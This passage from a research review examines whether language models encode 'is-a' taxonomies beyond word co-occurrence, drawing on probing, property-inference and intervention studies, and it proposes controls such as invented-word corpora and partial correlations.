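Evidence for one of these readings is not evidence for the others. Vectors that reflect only counts could still drive a model's answers about categories, and a direction perfectly specific to "is-a" could exist in the network without affecting any output. Much of the disagreement between Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart comes from treating evidence for one reading as evidence for another.

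### More than counts of neighbouring words

Hu and colleagues studied 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into six short prompts, including "Thinking of the conceptual category of" followed by the word. For each model, they tabulated the similarity between the hidden states of every pair of words. They compared the tables from different models using a score that ignores scale and equals 1 for a perfect match. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 through most of their layers.

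The models matched one another much better than they matched word2vec or GloVe, which builds word vectors from counts. They also matched one another better than they did when Hu and colleagues shuffled the words among the positions in the prompts, and this gap grew in deeper layers. Shared spelling cannot explain the gap, because shuffling destroyed the meaning of the context but kept the same tokens.

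The comparison with word2vec is less convincing. Large models train on overlapping collections of web text, while the word2vec vectors come from Google News, so some of the agreement between models could reflect similar training data. A better baseline would use counts from the model's own training text, which is possible for Pythia because its training data are public. Comparing count vectors from two different collections would also show how much agreement to expect from counts alone. Hu and colleagues also tested shared geometry in general, not "is-a" structure.

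An artificial corpus could settle the matter more cleanly, because its designer can set taxonomy and co-occurrence independently. Suppose that a made-up language contains these four sentences equally often:

- every dax is a blick
- no dax is a zorp
- every wug is a zorp
- no wug is a blick

Suppose a model is trained on the sentences "every dax is a blick", "no dax is a zorp", "every wug is a zorp" and "no wug is a blick", each repeated equally often. "Dax" and "wug" each appear as often with "blick" as with "zorp", and "every" and "no" each appear equally often with all four invented words. Exchanging "every" and "no" throughout reverses the taxonomy but leaves all these counts unchanged, even if they record word order and distance. The taxonomy depends on which three words occur together, so vectors built from pair counts cannot capture it, and a model that learns it must have used more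 than pair counts.

The designer can then add sentences in which the dax often appears near zorps, such as "the dax slept beside the zorp". The statements put the dax among the blicks, while co-occurrence puts it among the zorps. Comparing the model's geometry with both arrangements would show which it matches, and asking the model about the dax would show whether its answers match the same one. The result might change during training, since earlier work found that models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. A small network trained on such sentences may differ from Gemma, whose training text contains both kinds of information for most words.

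Invented words allow a similar test in an existing model. A new word has no co-occurrence history, so the model must work out its category from the prompt. Consider two definitions:

- A dax is a small bird that nests in baskets.
- A dax is a small basket that birds nest in.

The words around "dax" are almost the same in the two sentences, but only the first dax is an animal. A representation that only averaged those words would place both daxes in about the same position. Neither sentence contains "animal", so to classify both correctly, the model has to combine the prompt with a link between birds and animals from its training. Researchers could also score the hidden state of "dax" on the animal vector, which would test the geometry and the answers on the same word.

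### Related words that are not "is-a" pairs

In ordinary text, the most informative word pairs are those that are far apart in the taxonomy but often appear together, or close in the taxonomy but rarely appear together. "Dog" and "leash" are an example of the first kind. "Whale" and "bat" are an example of the second, since both are mammals but the words probably seldom appear in the same sentence. Researchers would need to make sure that "bat" means the animal. Whale and bat should be closer than dog and leash if the geometry follows the taxonomy, and farther apart if it follows association.

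Such pairs should have low direct counts and also be far apart in vectors built from the whole table of counts. The second condition is needed because words can share neighbours, as whale and bat do with "species" and "mammal", and the experiments of Karkada and colleagues on months showed that shared neighbours can restore a pattern after the direct counts are removed. Researchers should also choose pairs using one half of the text and measure co-occurrence again in the other half, because extreme counts are partly due to chance and tend to be less extreme when measured again.

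Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) ran a behavioural test in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They told a model that a category has an invented property, for example that birds are "daxable", and asked whether something else is daxable too. A model that relies on the taxonomy should extend the property to robins but not to bees. Because the property is invented, the model can't answer from remembered facts, such as which animals can fly.

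The study used 44 categories and 1,281 kinds of object, and measured similarity in two ways. The word-sense measure comes from vectors in the language model ALBERT, with a separate vector for each sense. The other measure, SPoSE, comes from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. For each category with k members, the study added k non-members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar.

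| Category and measure | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle (word-sense) | car 0.85, sled 0.70, hot-air balloon 0.59 | headlight 0.82, spinach 0.11, calzone 0.09 |
| bird (SPoSE) | eagle 0.95, pelican 0.90, penguin 0.82 | bee 0.92, gazelle 0.87, cabinet 0.08 |

By these measures, a bee is more like a bird than a penguin is, and a headlight is more like a vehicle than a sled is. A sled is a kind of vehicle and a headlight is part of one, so the second example compares "is-a" with "part-of" at nearly equal relatedness.

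Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered in line with the taxonomy for 84% to 90% of the word-sense pairs and 79% to 85% of the SPoSE pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, but that baseline is too low because of how the non-members were selected. A rule that extends the property to everything except the clearly dissimilar items would be right on all k members and the k/2 dissimilar non-members, and wrong only on the k/2 similar non-members. It would score 1.5k out of 2k, or 75%, without any taxonomy. The SPoSE result is only 4 to 10 percentage points higher.

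Separate results for the difficult pairs are therefore more informative. For members with low similarity, the models mostly gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". For non-members with high similarity, the average probability of "yes" rose but seldom exceeded a half, except for Llama 3 8B on the SPoSE pairs. Similarity alone would produce the opposite pattern, so the answers also reflect category membership.

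The answers also varied with similarity. Rank correlations were 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-sense measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE. But this does not show that the models lack a taxonomy. Rodriguez and colleagues cite Sloman's 1998 experiments, in which people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of six relations holds between two words, using more than 6.8 million examples and vectors from three types of language model. Hypernyms, hyponyms, parts and wholes occupied fairly distinct regions around a target word, whereas synonyms and antonyms were harder to separate. This is some evidence that "is-a" has its own geometry, but also that part-of does. Cao and colleagues also summarise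 work by Proietti and Lenci on about 1,000 part–whole pairs in LLaMA-2-7B, which found a common part-to-whole direction only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found a different order of difficulty. Their linear probe chose among synonym, antonym, hypernym, hyponym and unrelated, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the best layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it recognised 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" appear in similar contexts, so the high score suggests that the vectors contain more than similarity of context. But many English antonyms contain a telltale prefix such as "un-". The two studies gave their probes different inputs, which may explain why they disagree. Using pairs matched for co-occurrence in either study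 would show how much of the probe's success comes from different relations having different typical degrees of association.

### Which word is the parent?

Cosine similarity, like symmetric co-occurrence counts, cannot by itself show which word in an "is-a" pair is more general. Text does contain this information in phrases like "sparrows and other birds", which put the specific word first, and counts that record word order would pick up some of it. Learning which word is more general would therefore require more than symmetric counts, but not more than lexical statistics.

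A probe can get the direction right without representing a relation. In the linear classifier on joined word vectors, with weights a for the first word and b for the second, reversing the pair changes the score by

score(x, y) − score(y, x) = (a − b) · x − (a − b) · y

The classifier thus decides direction by giving each word a number and comparing the two numbers. If the number were the word's depth in the taxonomy, the classifier would get the direction of every true "is-a" pair right. Word frequency could roughly substitute for depth, so this test also needs the frequency-matched and reversed pairs described earlier.

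A more flexible classifier, which Cao and colleagues discuss, multiplies the two vectors through a matrix W:

score(x, y) = xᵀ W y

A bilinear probe scores a word pair as xᵀWy, so the scores for the two word orders differ by xᵀ(W − Wᵀ)y, which depends on both words jointly. If W is symmetric, this difference is zero and the probe cannot detect the direction of the relation.

A model can capture both relatedness and generality without capturing "is-a". Suppose it had a symmetric measure of association and one generality score per word, and accepted any strongly associated pair whose second word was more general. It would accept (dog, animal) and reject both (animal, dog) and (dog, furniture). But it would also accept (headlight, vehicle) and (bee, bird) if it scored "vehicle" and "bird" as more general. A good test of direction should therefore include pairs like these as well as reversed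 pairs.

*The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) describes a reversal test for the part-of relation. The researchers ask a model whether the wheel is a part of the car and, only if it answers correctly, whether the car is a part of the wheel. A wrong second answer therefore shows a problem with direction rather than ignorance of the pair. The same test would work for "is-a", with "Is every bird an animal?" followed by "Is every animal a bird?". Adding "Is every headlight a vehicle?" would catch the shortcut above.

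Xiong supplies a directional test of the geometry. He had GPT-4o list attributes for each domain, such as "can fly", and label which WordNet concepts have them. He then estimated a direction for each attribute and gave each concept a profile π, normalised to length 1, of how strongly it points in those directions. The score for "A is included in B" is

Σ w(B) σ(π_A) / Σ w(B), where w(B) = log(1 + exp(π_B)) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

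with the sums over attributes. It is high when A has the attributes that matter most for B. For instance, let there be three attributes, flying, hunting and swimming, with made-up profiles (1, 0, 0) for bird, (0.71, 0.71, 0) for eagle and (0, 0, 1) for fish. The score for "eagle is a bird" is 0.63, compared with 0.59 for both "bird is an eagle" and "eagle is a fish". The gap is small, but it has the right sign because the eagle has the bird's attribute and an extra one.

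On animals, this method predicted WordNet's inclusion relations in Llama 3.1 8B with an F1 score of 77.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of predicted relations that are right with the share of true relations that the method finds. A baseline built from averages scored 66.7, and a random baseline scored 47.3. For concepts of cognition, the scores were 69.6, 56.8 and 49.8, in the same order.

It is unclear how much of this result comes from Llama. Xiong fits the directions to GPT-4o's labels, which already contain much of the taxonomy because most birds share attributes that fish lack. Xiong's comparison also has no co-occurrence baseline. Running the same procedure on word2vec vectors would show whether the directional score requires a language model. Scores on reversed pairs alone would show how much of the F1 score comes from detecting direction rather than from telling related concepts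 from unrelated ones.

Transitivity is another property that association lacks. If a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal, a spaniel is an animal. Cao and colleagues point out that earlier probes trained on direct and indirect pairs together, so a probe could learn the indirect pairs directly from examples. They recommend training only on direct pairs and testing on indirect ones.

### Correcting for co-occurrence

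Researchers may prefer to use all word pairs and remove the effect of co-occurrence statistically. A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third has been held fixed. For geometry G, tree T and co-occurrence C, it is

(r_GT − r_GC · r_TC) / √((1 − r_GC²)(1 − r_TC²))

where r_GT is the ordinary correlation between G and T, and so on. All the correlations in the following example are invented. Suppose that closeness in the model's space correlates 0.5 with closeness in the tree and 0.7 with co-occurrence, and that tree and co-occurrence correlate 0.6. The partial correlation is then

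(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.08 / 0.571 = 0.14

A test for taxonomy beyond co-occurrence has to account for the dependence between word pairs. With 300 words there are 44,850 pairs, so a correlation of 0.14 would look highly significant, but each word takes part in 299 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A fairer test shuffles the words' places in the tree many times and recalculates the correlation each time. Hu and colleagues use a similar procedure, with 200 permutations, when they compare models.

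Measurement error is a more serious problem. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is real. Co-occurrence counts are noisy for rare words, and counts from Wikipedia are only a stand-in for those in a model's training text. If their reliability is 0.8, noise has weakened both correlations with co-occurrence, and dividing by √0.8 corrects them. They rise from 0.7 to 0.78 and from 0.6 to 0.67, and the partial correlation becomes

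(0.5 − 0.525) / √(0.3875 × 0.55) = −0.025 / 0.462 = −0.05

After the correction, the apparent effect of taxonomy beyond co-occurrence disappears, because it came from a part of co-occurrence that the counts missed and the tree partly captures. In this example, the corrected value is positive only if the reliability of the counts exceeds 0.84. Noise in the geometry or the tree distances matters less, because correcting for it multiplies both terms of the numerator by the same factor and cannot change the sign.

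The correction also assumes linear relationships. Nava and Wyart's average co-occurrence measure falls roughly exponentially with tree distance, so a linear correction may remove only part of the effect of co-occurrence. Matching pairs on co-occurrence avoids this assumption but does not solve the problem of noise.

Controlling for co-occurrence can also remove real knowledge. Suppose people write about birds and animals together because birds are animals, and a model learns its taxonomy entirely from the resulting counts. Tree and co-occurrence still correlate at 0.6, and co-occurrence and geometry at 0.7. Because the tree affects the geometry only through co-occurrence, tree and geometry correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and their partial correlation controlling for co-occurrence is exactly 0. Yet the model's geometry reflects the tree, and the model could use it to answer questions about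 categories.

Suppose instead that co-occurrence follows topics, and that the tree resembles those topics without influencing either the text or the model. The three correlations can be the same as before, and the partial correlation is again 0, so it does not show whether co-occurrence is a step in the learning process or a confound. A value of 0 would be evidence against structure beyond pair counts, but would leave open whether the model has learned a taxonomy in either of the other senses.

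Controls for similarity can remove taxonomic information in the same way. In the SPoSE measure, Rodriguez and colleagues represent a category like bird by the average of its members' vectors. Each member is therefore compared with an average that includes its own vector, so it scores as more similar to the category than an equally bird-like non-member. Controlling for this similarity removes some of the difference between members and non-members that the test is supposed to detect.

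### Changing the network from inside

Interventions can show whether an answer depends on a particular part of a hidden state, but they need to change the model's output. Park and colleagues' steering table does not show such a change, because its results follow from the unembeddings alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of a hidden state that carries a chosen variable, here whether B is a kind of A. Suppose the question in one prompt is whether a property of birds extends to orchids, and in another whether it extends to robins. The method copies part of a hidden state from the robin run into the orchid run and checks whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Training on 3,000 prompts selects which directions in the hidden state to copy.

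This training, like a flexible probe, could create an effect, so they also trained the method to produce two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", in place of "yes" and "no". It succeeded less often in that control than in the real task. Copying worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Copying at the first noun had little effect.

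They then tested the trained interventions only on difficult pairs, meaning members with low similarity to the category and non-members with high similarity. The table gives the best success rate in each model.

| Model | Word-sense, all kinds of pair | Word-sense, difficult pairs | SPoSE, all kinds of pair | SPoSE, difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
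| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The results on the difficult pairs also give evidence for a taxonomy. If the copied part carried only similarity, it would favor the wrong answer on nearly all of these pairs, and the success rate would be far below half.

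The drop on difficult pairs may partly reflect the models' own mistakes. On the full set of pairs, the intervention succeeds about as often as the untouched models answer correctly. If half of the pairs were difficult and an untouched model got 95% of the easy ones right, an overall accuracy of 80% would mean 65% on the difficult ones. Measuring the untouched models' accuracy on the difficult pairs would show whether the copied part is more entangled than the answers are.

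A separate experiment trained the interventions only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that either similarity or taxonomy could explain every example. Success then fell substantially on the difficult pairs, in every model and at every position. When the training data fit both explanations, the method mostly finds similarity. A probe or concept vector estimated from typical members and unrelated words has the same ambiguity.

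Sakata and colleagues' interventions also show that a direction can help identify a category without having much effect on the model's answers. Their baseline that averages the hidden states of a parent's children is the closest equivalent in their experiments to Park and colleagues' concept vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, these averages identified the right parent in a fair share of cases, but adding and subtracting them changed the model's answer in only 5% to 18% of cases in four domains and 42% for locations. The linear maps changed it more often in every domain. A category's average position may therefore look taxonomic while the model's answers depend mainly on something else. The experiment used hidden states, and the results might differ for unembeddings.

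Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and intervened on individual features. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a small set of features strengthened the signal for either hypernyms or hyponyms. The hyponym signal was easy to weaken by removing features, but the hypernym signal was not, which suggests that the model stores the hypernym signal in several places. But they measured the signal with their probe and make no claim about the words that the model would output.

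Images can test a model's category knowledge without naming the object in the prompt. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to an image encoder and withheld hypernyms from the training that linked the two. The combined model could still give the hypernym of a pictured object, even when this training included none, so the link from dogs to animals, for example, must have come from the language model. When they scrambled which labels went with which images, the model kept this ability only if the images within each category looked alike. As in the property experiments, the result depended on both category knowledge and similarity.

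A stronger test of whether the model uses a taxonomy would check whether an edit has consistent consequences. If the model does use one, Sakata and colleagues' edit that moves Paris from France to Germany should leave the continent as Europe, while an edit that moves Paris to Japan should change it to Asia. An edit that only made the word "Japan" more likely would not change the continent. Asking whether Paris now has an invented property of Japanese cities would also test inheritance.
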